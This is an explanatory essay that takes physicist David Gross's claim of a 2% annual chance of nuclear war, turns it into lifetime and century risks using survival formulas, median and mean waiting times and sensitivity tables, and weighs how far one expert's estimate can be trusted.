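# Estimating catastrophic risk over decades from one expert's annual rate

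## The claim that we have about 35 years, and the terms needed to judge it

Estimates of catastrophic risk usually give a chance per year or per century. To get the risk over a human lifetime from a yearly chance, we have to project it over decades, and the result depends on how good the yearly figure is and how the risk changes over that time. Nuclear war is a useful case to study because people have long guessed at its yearly chance, and one recent guess came with the unusually concrete conclusion that we have about 35 years.

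In April 2026 the American theoretical physicist David Gross said that people alive today have about 35 years left. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the force that holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons, and he had just received a $3 million Breakthrough Prize for his career. He made the claim in a Live Science interview with Tia Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*. Ghose asked whether physics would be closer to a unified theory of the forces in 50 years, and Gross answered that the chances of living another 50 years were very small because of the danger of nuclear war.

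Even after the Cold War, with arms control treaties in force, some estimates put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year. The expert argued that 2% is more likely now because things have become much worse since then. At 2% a year, he said, the "expected lifetime" is about 35 years. At the same rate, he considered humanity's chance of lasting 100 years very small and its chance of lasting 200 "infinitesimal".

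Gross did not present the 2% as more than it was. He told Ghose that it was a crude estimate, not a rigorous one, and that he would like to have a solid one, though he also thought he was being conservative. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'*, he went through the numbers again for the interviewer's sons, aged 11 and six: a "mean lifetime" of 67 years at 1% a year, and 35 years at 2%. By 1 July, according to a press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists, he was speaking of a half-life of 34 years, the time by which the war has an even chance of having happened. (Half-life is the wording that fits the number; the mean would be longer.)

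### Why Gross doubles the rate

Gross doesn't say in either interview whose estimate the 1% is. A figure of that size was in circulation. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015), also a physicist, wrote that some people guess the chance that humanity wipes itself out is 1% a year, some guess much lower values such as 0.0001 (1 in 10,000), and some guess higher. But humanity wiping itself out is a much narrower event than a nuclear war.

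Much of the increase from 1% to 2% comes from the loss of arms control. Gross's statement that all the treaties have gone is somewhat overstated, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still operates, though it is weakened. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without a final document, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The most recent treaty to be lost was New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and expired on 5 February 2026. NPR's *The U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty also gave the two countries inspections of each other's bases and more than 25,000 notifications about weapons over 15 years, so they lost information as well as limits when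 it ended.

Gross also points to the number of nuclear powers, now nine, a count SIPRI confirms. At Lindau he argued that mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, works imperfectly between two rivals and has no stable outcome among three, let alone nine. This is a weaker reason for a doubling of the risk since the late twentieth century than it seems, because eight of the nine already had nuclear weapons before 2000 and only North Korea has joined since. The bigger change is in China, which now has around 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country.

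Gross also cites Russia's war in Ukraine, the American bombing of Iran, and a clash between India and Pakistan that he describes as almost a war. That clash was a brief armed conflict in May 2025. SIPRI reports that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Whether the conflict should raise one's estimate depends on whether one sees it as a near miss or as a demonstration that nuclear-armed states can stop in time. Gross also worries that leaders with 20 minutes to decide on a launch may hand the decision to AI systems, which sometimes hallucinate. This is mostly a reason to expect a higher rate later.

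These are decent reasons to think that the risk has gone up, but they don't show by how much. Someone could accept all of them and estimate the risk at 1.3% or at 5%. A few facts also count against an increase. The treaties whose loss Gross laments cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to roughly a seventh of that, and most of that reduction has so far lasted beyond the treaties. SIPRI estimates that the Russian and American stockpiles stayed about the same size in 2025, although it expects deployments to rise in the years ahead. Gross sees an arms race already under way, but the experts NPR drew on did not expect the end of New START to set one off immediately.

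### The terms and the formula

The *annual probability*, p, is the chance that the event happens within one year, given that it has not happened before. Gross's 2% is an annual probability. The *hazard rate* expresses the same risk as a continuous rate per year. The term is standard in medical statistics, where *Survival Analysis Part I* describes the hazard as the instantaneous event rate for an individual who has survived to that moment. The two numbers are nearly equal when the risk is small, so an annual probability of 2% corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.0202 per year.

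The *survival probability*, S(T), is the chance that the event has not happened by the end of T years. For a patient this would be the chance of still being alive T years after a diagnosis. The *cumulative risk* is whatever remains, 1 − S(T): the chance that the event happens at least once in the period. If the annual probability is the same every year, then

S(T) = (1 − p)^T

To get through T years, the world has to get through each year in turn. The chance of getting through each year, once reached, is 1 − p, and these chances multiply, which gives the formula.

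If the risk of nuclear war is 2% a year, the chance of getting through one year without one is 0.98. The chance is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 for two years and 0.98^10, or about 0.817, for ten, so the cumulative risk over the decade is about 18.3%. Adding 2% ten times gives 20%, which is slightly too high because each year's 2% applies only to the cases that got through the earlier years. Among 10,000 copies of the world, 200 would have a nuclear war in the first year, 196 of the remaining 9,800 would have one in the second, and about 192 would in the third.

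Gross told Scientific American that the probability "accumulates". The cumulative probability does rise over time, but if the annual rate is constant, a world that reaches the 2050s without a catastrophe will face the same risk each year as it does now.

Engineers usually write the continuous version, S(T) = e^(−λT), where λ is the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 0.02 gives a ten-year risk of 18.1%, so the choice of version hardly matters here. *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this model for the long middle part of a component's life, after the early failures and before it wears out. The same formula describes radioactive decay, which Gross uses as a comparison.

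### A degree of belief

For radioactive atoms, the rate in the formula is a frequency that physicists measure by counting the decays in a large sample. Nobody can do the same for nuclear war, because there is only one world, and its present combination of arsenals, leaders and quarrels will not recur. Gross's 2% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly he expects the event given what he knows.

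*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, explains the difference with weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain tomorrow is also predicting a day that happens only once, but anyone can go through a few hundred such forecasts and check whether it rained about one time in six, which is impossible to do for human extinction.

The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because the Moon preserves a record of past impacts. In 2022 Jean-Marc Salotti used that record to estimate the odds of an extinction-level impact on Earth in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, had given a personal estimate of 1 in 1 million for extinction by asteroid. The two estimates differ by a factor of 300, which is not reassuring, and the article describes Salotti's as very uncertain.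 Still, critics can check how Salotti used the lunar record. Gross offers no comparable evidence for the 2%, only a list of things that have got worse.

The article suggests treating numbers like Ord's mainly as a ranking. Ord puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, so readers learn which worries him more even if neither value is accurate. Limiting degrees of belief to rankings would invalidate the 35-year estimate, because a ranking can't be compounded over years, but this limit seems too strict. People who work with degrees of belief commonly mean them as quantities, such as the odds at which they would bet, and Gross clearly means his that way. However, such a quantity can be badly wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. The chance of a decade without nuclear war is 82% if the annual risk is 2% and 95% if it is 0.5%, so ten years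 without one would be unsurprising under either estimate.

### Three events under one name

Gross talks about "nuclear war" without saying how large a war he has in mind. At least three different events go by that name in claims like his:

- any use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict, down to a single detonation on a battlefield
- a nuclear war that kills millions of people
- an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects

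These events are nested. A nuclear war that ended humanity would also kill millions, and any nuclear war that kills millions involves the use of a nuclear weapon, so the annual probability can only fall as one goes down the list. The size of the drop matters. If, for illustration, 2% is right for nuclear war in general and one such war in ten would be an existential catastrophe, the annual probability of existential catastrophe is 0.2%.

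In the interviews, Gross moves between these events. He told Scientific American that practically everyone could vanish in 24 hours, but later in the same conversation he imagined a "small" nuclear war that kills a few hundred million people and reminds the rest how precarious things are. With Ghose, he went straight from the chance of nuclear war to the chance that humanity lasts a century, and then to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why no other civilisation has made contact. He thinks they have killed themselves. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), which came from a meeting that Gross helped to bring about, has much the same ambiguity. It warns of a challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". This is defensible as a statement about the worst case, but it gives no reason to apply the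 whole 2% to that case.

The 35-year figure also assumes that a nuclear war would kill the person in question. Gross states this assumption and calls it pretty safe. It may well be safe for a child in New York in an all-out exchange between the United States and Russia. He points out that a single missile can deliver ten half-megaton warheads to the New York area. But one of his reasons for raising the rate to 2% is the tension between India and Pakistan, and a war between those two countries could kill millions of people while a child in New York survived.

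A regional war would most obviously affect people on other continents through the climate, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Tegmark holds that 200 nuclear weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophic global cold spell. If he is right, Gross's assumption applies to more wars than it first appears to. But even such a cold spell would fall far short of killing everyone whose lifetime the 35 years are meant to describe.

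### What the claim assumes

For "about 35 years" to follow from 2% a year, four things have to be true.

1. The rate is right. This means right for the event in question, and not for some broader or narrower one. Both the original 1% and the doubling are matters of judgement.

2. There is no doubt about the rate. Gross calls his 2% crude and then calculates with it as though it were exact. Someone who thinks that the true figure could be 0.2% or 4% has more than one long-run figure to consider.

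3. The rate stays constant for decades. NIST's examples of natural phenomena with a constant rate are the arrival of cosmic-ray particles and the ticks of a Geiger counter, and international politics does not much resemble either. Gross does not believe in a constant rate himself: he hopes to bring it down to 0.1%, which he says could give humanity a few hundred years, and he offers the 35 years as what happens "unless something is done". Conditions have already shifted since he spoke. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, although their joint statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks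 on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. It is hard to say whether that moves the annual probability at all.

4. The event is as deadly as Gross assumes. Any nuclear war that counts towards the 2% has to kill the person whose remaining years he is estimating, wherever it breaks out and however few weapons the two sides use.

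## From an annual rate to a lifetime or century figure

If we assume for now that Gross's annual rate is known with certainty and never changes, the 35-year figure follows by arithmetic as a median. In the April interviews, Gross presented it as an average.

### The median and the mean

At a constant rate of 2% a year, the war could come next month or in 200 years. A single number like "35 years" summarizes this wide spread of possible waiting times, usually by giving the median or the mean.

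The *median waiting time* is the half-life under another name. To find it, set the survival probability to one half and solve for T:

e^(−λT) = 1/2, so λT = ln 2, and T = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

With a hazard rate of 0.02, this gives 34.7 years. Compounding 0.98 year by year gives 34.3 years. At an annual rate of 1%, both methods give about 69 years.

The *mean waiting time* is the average over all the ways things could go. One way to get it is to add up the chances of reaching each year. The world is certain to enter the first year, it enters the second with a chance of 0.98, the third with a chance of 0.98², and so on. The sum is the average number of years it enters, counting the one in which the war breaks out:

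1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50

In the continuous version, the sum becomes the area under the survival curve, so the mean is 1/λ, or 100 years at an annual rate of 1%. NIST lists this mean and the median, ln 2/λ, among the key formulas of the exponential model.

The mean wait is longer than the median because a wait can't be shorter than zero but can be very long. In half of the possible histories, the war comes before the median of 35 years, after about 15 years on average. In the other half, it comes after about 85 years on average, so the overall mean is 50 years. Only 36% of the histories reach 50 years without a war.

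Flood engineers name floods by their average recurrence interval. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and recurs every 100 years on average. The chance of at least one such flood in a given century is 63%, and the median wait is 69 years. The name misleads many people. *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years*, from GFDRR, a World Bank partnership on disaster risk, says the most common mistake is believing that such a flood comes only once a century.

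### What Gross's 35 and 67 years are

Gross described his 35 years as an "expected" lifetime to Ghose and as a "mean" lifetime to Scientific American. In statistics both words refer to the mean, which is 50 years at 2% a year and 100 years at 1%. His figures of 35 and 67 years are close to the medians, 34 and 69. An editor's note in Live Science added to the confusion by defining the expected lifetime as the average time until a nuclear war and then comparing the calculation to the one for a half-life.

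Gross correctly used the term "half-life" on other occasions. He gave the German Physical Society's *Max-von-Laue-Lecture* in Erlangen on 19 March 2026, a month before the interviews, and ended by putting the "half-life of humanity" at around 35 years, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. He spoke of a half-life again at Lindau, where, according to Konsevych (2026), in *The world needs you*, he correctly calculated that at 1% a year the chance that civilisation has survived falls to about one half after roughly 70 years. Konsevych also reports that Gross attributed the 1% to William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense, whereas the interviews give no source for it. Both April interviews are edited transcripts, so the slip may not be his.

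Taken literally, the published wording makes 35 years the mean, which implies a rate of 1/35, or 2.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through a century is under 6%. At the 2% a year that Gross proposes, it is 13%.

Perhaps "mean lifetime" was meant in its everyday sense. Gross had just asked the interviewer how long his sons would live, and the interviewer hoped for at least 75 to 80 years. In that setting a mean lifetime could be an ordinary life expectancy, with the risk of nuclear war added to the usual causes of death. If a child would otherwise live another L years, and a war would certainly kill the child, the average number of years left is

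(1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

This is the same area under the survival curve as before, cut off at L because the child would have died of something else by then. Boys aged 11 and 6 who would otherwise live to about 80 have some 70 years left. At 2% a year, the formula gives them about 38 years, which is close enough to 35 for a crude estimate.

The average doesn't fit Gross's other number, though. He gave 67 years for someone born today, at a 1% annual risk. At that risk, a newborn who would otherwise live to 80 would live about 55 years on average. For the average to be 67, the newborn would otherwise have to live to 111. The median is within two years of both his numbers, so it is the better explanation.

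### Fifty, 100 and 200 years

Ghose asked Gross why he thought people would blow themselves up within 35 years, "give or take". That phrase suits a forecast with a margin on either side of a most likely date, but a constant annual rate makes the first year the most likely one for the war. At 2% a year, there is a 10% chance that the war comes within about five years and a 10% chance that it takes longer than 114 years.

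Gross also described the chances of lasting 50, 100 and 200 years. At a constant 2%, they are:

- 36% for 50 years
- 13% for 100 years
- 1.8% for 200 years

Gross was wrong to call the chance of surviving another 50 years "very small". At his annual rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is better than one in three. The annual probability would have to be nearly 6% to bring it down to 5%. A middle-aged listener may die of other causes within 50 years, but Gross gave nuclear war as the reason the chance was so small.

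He also called the chance of lasting 100 years "very small", though whether 13% fits that description is more a matter of taste. It is a little less than the chance of rolling a six with one die. The chance of lasting 200 years, which he called infinitesimal, is small at about 1 in 57, but people insure themselves against much less likely events.

He was too cautious in the other direction when he said that a rate of 0.1% could give humanity "a few hundred years". The median at that rate is 693 years, and the chance of surviving 300 is 74%. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists correctly used the mean for the same rate, saying that 0.1% a year would imply about 1,000 years before one should expect the destruction of civilisation. The word "expect" needs care here, because there is a 63% chance that the destruction comes within those 1,000 years.

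### Cumulative risk at six annual rates

The table gives the cumulative risk over T years, 1 − (1 − p)^T, for annual rates p from 1/40 of Gross's rate to 1.5 times it. The 80-year column represents a lifetime, which GFDRR also assumes is 80 years in its tool for converting flood return periods into lifetime chances.

| Annual probability | 10 years | 35 years | 80 years | 100 years | Median wait | Mean wait |
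|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 1,386 years | 2,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 693 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 16.1% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 138 years | 200 years |
| 1% | 9.6% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 63.4% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 2% | 18.3% | 50.7% | 80.1% | 86.7% | 34 years | 50 years |
| 3% | 26.3% | 65.6% | 91.3% | 95.2% | 23 years | 33 years |

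These figures are all calculated as if the annual rate were known and constant. Uncertainty about the rate especially affects the long-run figures.

Even the low rates produce risks that few people would accept if they had the choice. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Bunn (2026) makes this point with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, which he says adds up over the long term. In the table, it comes to 7.7% over a lifetime. Someone who thinks Gross's 2% annual rate is 20 times too high should still put the century risk at nearly one in ten.

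### How far the result moves when the rate moves

In the table, doubling the annual rate nearly doubles the century risk when the rate is low, but raises it by a smaller proportion when the rate is high. Going from 0.05% to 0.1% raises the century risk from 4.9% to 9.5%, while going from 1% to 2% raises it from 63% to 87%. This happens because a probability can't exceed 100%. When the risk is already high, much of any extra danger falls on cases in which the war would have happened anyway.

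The derivative of the cumulative risk with respect to the hazard rate measures this:

d/dλ (1 − e^(−λT)) = T · e^(−λT)

When the annual rate is close to zero, the slope over a century is about 100, so an extra 0.1 percentage points a year adds nearly 10 points to the century risk. (Going from no risk to 0.1% adds 9.5 points.) At 2% a year the slope is 100 × e^(−2), or 13.5, so the same increase adds about 1.4 points. The full calculation gives 1.3 points, because the slope keeps falling between 2% and 2.1%.

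For proportional changes the useful measure is the *elasticity*: the percentage by which the cumulative risk rises when the rate rises by 1% of its own value. It is the slope multiplied by λ and divided by the cumulative risk, which simplifies to

λT / (e^(λT) − 1)

An elasticity of 1 means the risk changes in proportion to the rate, while an elasticity near 0 means a change in the rate hardly affects the risk.

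| Annual probability | Chance of a century without the event | Points added to century risk by an extra 0.1 points a year | Elasticity of century risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95.1% | 9.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 8.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 60.6% | 5.8 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 13.3% | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 0.5 | 0.16 |

If Gross's annual rate is too high by a tenth, his century risk is too high by only about 3%. The claim that a nuclear war is likely within 100 years is fairly robust, because even half his rate gives a 63% chance.

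The elasticity depends only on the product λT, so a shorter period has the same effect as a lower rate. Over ten years at 2% it is 0.90, so a small percentage error in the rate causes a nearly equal percentage error in the risk for the decade. A disagreement over whether the rate is 1% or 2% makes a modest difference to the risk over a century, but a difference of nearly a factor of two to the risk over the next ten years.

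The survival probability has no such ceiling. Over a century, it is 37% at an annual risk of 1%, 13% at 2% and 5% at 3%. Each additional percentage point of annual risk divides it by almost 2.8. Going from 2% to 3% adds less than nine points to the chance of a war but cuts the chance of avoiding one by nearly two thirds. Anyone who hears only the first figure may conclude that the increase is unimportant.

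Century figures can also mislead people who want to reduce the risk. Lowering the annual rate from 2% to 1.9% reduces the century risk by 1.4 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% reduces it by 8.6. But each cut raises the chance of a century without nuclear war by just over a tenth of its previous value, and the second cut is possible only after the rate has fallen to 0.2%. The smaller reduction at high rates therefore doesn't show that arms control is hardly worthwhile until the world is already fairly safe.

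### From a cumulative figure back to a rate

Many forecasts come as a single figure for a long period, and comparing them with Gross's 2% means running the formula backwards. If F is the cumulative risk over T years, then

λ = −ln(1 − F) / T and p = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/T)

Health economists routinely convert risks between time periods, because medical studies tend to report survival over several years while the economists' models run in one-year steps. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a protocol for a Belgian study of delayed cancer care, shows how to convert rates to probabilities and back.

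*Cost-effectiveness assessment of liquid biopsy for early detection of lung cancer*, a study set in Brazil, starts from five-year survival rates of 53.5% for patients whose cancer is still localised when doctors find it and 3.9% for patients with advanced disease. For the localised cases, the formula gives an annual probability of death of 11.8%. Dividing the five-year risk of 46.5% by five gives 9.3%, which is somewhat too low. The error is much larger for the advanced cases, where dividing 96.1% by five gives 19.2% a year rather than the correct 47.7%. A model that used 19.2% would have about 34% of these patients alive after five years instead of 3.9%.

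Dividing Gross's century risk of 87% by 100 goes wrong in the same way. It gives 0.87% a year, less than half the rate that produced the 87%, and compounding the 0.87% over a century gives only 58%.

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years is the opposite error. At 2% a year, it would make nuclear war certain over 50 years and 200% likely over a century. The shortcut is harmless when the product is below about 10%, since it then overstates the risk by at most about a twentieth.

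Both errors are common enough in seismology that the US Geological Survey (USGS) warns against them in *Earthquake Hazards 201*. USGS hazard maps show the level of ground shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about 1 in 475 a year. USGS puts the chance over 500 years at 63%, and compounding the 50-year figure ten times gives 65%, whereas multiplying it by ten would give 100%. To convert a cumulative risk r to an annual rate quickly, USGS suggests multiplying r by (1 + r/2) before dividing by the number of years. The result is accurate to within 2% for risks up to 20% and off by about 10% when the risk is 50%.

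*Nuclear weapons problem profile*, an assessment of how much good people can do by working on nuclear risk, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at something like 20–50%, which corresponds to 0.22–0.69% a year. Gross's 2% a year is three to nine times as high, a much wider gap than the century figures of 87% and 50% suggest.

High cumulative probabilities are a poor basis for estimating annual rates. Raising a century forecast from 5% to 6% raises the implied annual probability by about 0.01 percentage points. Raising it from 95% to 96% adds about 0.2 percentage points, roughly twenty times as much, yet few people could say which of those two forecasts they believe. A forecaster can convey a high annual rate better by giving the risk for a decade.

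USGS suggests checking such high figures against history. An event with a 95% chance of happening in a given period should happen 2.5 to 3 times on average in a period of that length (the exact number is −ln 0.05, or 3.0). If the historical record doesn't show this, USGS cautions, the 95% may not be credible. Gross's 87% corresponds to an average of two events, so anyone who accepts a constant 2% annual risk must also accept an average of two nuclear wars a century, supposing that the world carried on as before after the first.

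### From a nuclear war to an existential catastrophe

Everything so far concerns the chance of a nuclear war. Gross's phrase "half-life of humanity", which he used in Erlangen, suggests extinction, and the Scientific American article on game theory takes him to mean a 50% chance that the human species will be extinct in a little more than three decades. The arithmetic supports this only if every nuclear war would kill everyone.

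To get from the war to the catastrophe takes one more factor, the chance q that a nuclear war, if it happens, is existential:

annual probability of existential catastrophe = p × q

If p is Gross's 2% and q is, purely as an example, 1%, their product is 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. Over a century the risk is about 2%, and the median wait is nearly 3,500 years.

The 2% century figure assumes that the risk of nuclear war continues at 2% a year after a war that humanity survives, so that a century has two wars on average, each with a 1% chance of being existential. If the first war instead ended the danger, perhaps because the survivors disarmed, only that war would count, and the century figure would be 1% of 87%, or about 0.9%. The survivors might also rearm in a more hostile world and face a higher annual rate than before. The difference between 2% and 0.9% hardly matters for a rough estimate,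 but the result does depend on whether one multiplies the annual rate or the century risk by the chance that a war is existential.

The same step works for less extreme outcomes, such as one person's death. Gross assumes that a nuclear war would kill the interviewer's sons. If only half of the wars that make up his 2% would kill them, their annual risk of dying in one is 1%. This cancels his doubling of the rate, and the half-life returns from 34 years to 69.

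After the severity step, the result is no longer close to the 100% ceiling that made the century risk of war so insensitive to the annual rate. Raising the annual probability of war from 2% to 3% raises the century risk of war from 87% to 95%, but with q at 1% it raises the existential risk from 2% to 3%, an increase of half. The result is now nearly proportional to both the annual rate and q, so an error in either changes it by about the same percentage.

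Of the two, q is harder to estimate. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* reports estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years that range from 0.005% to 1%, and favours about 0.01%. Combined with its 20–50% chance of a nuclear war, the 0.01% implies that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 such wars would be existential. Dividing the lowest risk estimate by 50% and the highest by 20% gives values of q from 0.01% to 5%, a factor of 500. Over that range, Gross's 2% a year amounts to an existential risk of between about 0.02% and 9.5% a century.

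## How far one expert's estimate can be trusted

The 35-year claim can be no more reliable than the 2% annual rate behind it. That rate's reliability depends on how Gross arrived at it and how well people have judged similar risks in the past, because he neither measured it nor calculated it from a model.

### How a person arrives at 2%

Gross started from 1% a year, which by one account he got from William Perry, and doubled it in response to later events. People probably arrive at many personal estimates of rare events the same way, by taking a number already in circulation, adjusting it for the news and settling on a round figure.

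A starting number pulls people's estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high number come up on a roulette wheel. Perry's 1% is a much better starting point than a random number. But Gross's reasons are all about how the risk has changed, so they are evidence about whether it has doubled and hardly any evidence about its original level. If the figure in circulation had been 0.1%, he would have reached 0.2% by the same reasoning, and the century risk would be 18% instead of 87%.

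The adjustment is also imprecise. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out that people find it more natural to judge how dangerous a government or a situation is than how probable an event is. Unlike a probability, a sense of danger has no upper limit, and no standard method converts one into the other.

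Rounding adds a smaller error. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that 74% of the geopolitical forecasts they analysed were multiples of five percentage points, although the forecasters could choose any percentage. Someone who says 2% a year may mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. If the rate is constant, the median wait is 46 years at 1.5% and 27 years at 2.5%.

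### What makes expert judgement trustworthy

An expert's judgement deserves most trust when the expert knows the subject, finds out quickly and often whether earlier judgements were right, has a record that someone else has scored, and gives reasons that others can check. Weather forecasters meet all these conditions. Gross partly meets the last condition in estimating the risk of nuclear war.

Gross's expertise is in particle physics. A physicist can say a good deal about what a warhead does to a city, which helps in estimating how severe a war would be. But whether a war starts depends on how leaders behave in a crisis, how reliable their warning systems are and how they read each other's intentions, and particle physics doesn't help predict any of these. Gross helped bring about a meeting of Nobel laureates on the subject, but this doesn't make him a specialist in it.

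Nobody gets repeated feedback on forecasts of nuclear war, even over a career in nuclear strategy. People can still practise on other questions. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) review 67 published claims about existential hazards. They write that a few hours of basic training can teach most people to judge how sure they should be of their opinions. Few people who publish estimates of existential risk report having had such training. Gross hasn't cited any, or a scored record of forecasts on other subjects.

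Gross gives reasons for his estimate, and anyone can dispute them, but he doesn't say how much each one contributes. Beard and colleagues describe a procedure called evidential reasoning, in which an assessor states separately how far each piece of evidence should move the estimate. Gross might have said, for instance, that the loss of arms control multiplies the risk by 1.4 and the recent wars multiply it by 1.4 again, for a total of about 2. A reader who thought the clash between India and Pakistan was reassuring could then reduce the second factor and keep the first.

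A Nobel Prize affects how people receive the number, but it makes up for none of this. Beard and colleagues observe that the media and policymakers respond well to estimates from high-profile academics, and that people often accept a well-known individual's judgement more readily than a collective one. They also warn that overconfidence is a particular problem when experts attach their names to a figure. Selection is another reason for caution, because people who publish estimates of catastrophic risk usually worry about it. A physicist who thought the risk was 0.1% a year would have had less reason to bring it up when an interviewer asked him about unified theories.

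### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Very few researchers have tested expert judgement over decades. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on political forecasting, asked 13 experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that various candidates would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022. To count, a candidate had to declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one test explosion. Each list had 21 candidates, including countries with active weapons programmes, countries that had given theirs up, and terrorist groups. The 1997 experts also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation.

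Four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, based on their own accounts of their careers and publications. Nine of the 1997 forecasters counted as specialists in borders and secession. The others were well-educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the frequency with which such changes turned out to occur, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the scores for the 25-year questions:

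| | New nuclear powers | Changes of borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Actual frequency for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "No change" for every case | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The specialists did clearly better than the generalists on proliferation. Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea, which tested its first weapon in 2006. The specialists had given an average chance of 72% to the cases that came true within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists had given 52% and 13%. When the specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists, so they hadn't done better by giving high chances everywhere.

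On borders, specialists forecast no better than generalists. Both groups beat the simple rules, but the specialists' average score over all periods was slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference between forecasting nuclear proliferation and forecasting border changes lies in how much is known about each. Well-understood science determines the materials and engineering needed to build a bomb, and a specialist knows to ask whether a country has an active programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether allies or sanctions could persuade it to stop. Political science has no comparably firm principles about when borders change.

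Forecasting nuclear war seems more like forecasting border changes than forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that already has the weapons can start a nuclear war without a long, visible programme, and whether war breaks out depends on crises, decisions and accidents. If so, even a specialist in nuclear weapons may have little advantage in estimating the annual probability of war, and Gross isn't a specialist.

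The evidence is thin, though, as the researchers acknowledge. They had few forecasters, who worked quickly; most finished the proliferation questions in about an hour. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers rests entirely on three countries in one period.

There is little other evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more, so it looked for systematic checks of old ones and commissioned a new study. It concluded that very little can be learned about accuracy from these exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were.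 There was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, and often no plan to check the results, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

By these standards, Gross's forecast is better than most because it comes with a probability. But he doesn't say what would count as a nuclear war, and since 35 years is his median estimate, going that long without one would not prove him wrong.

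### Earlier forecasts of nuclear war

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty unless the powers agreed to restrict nuclear weapons. No country used one in war in the next decade, but the condition makes the forecast hard to score. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing except underground, yet the arms race went on. Gross attaches a similar condition, "unless something is done", and his defenders could appeal to it in the same way.

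In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar's office asked specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20%. No such attack occurred in those ten years.

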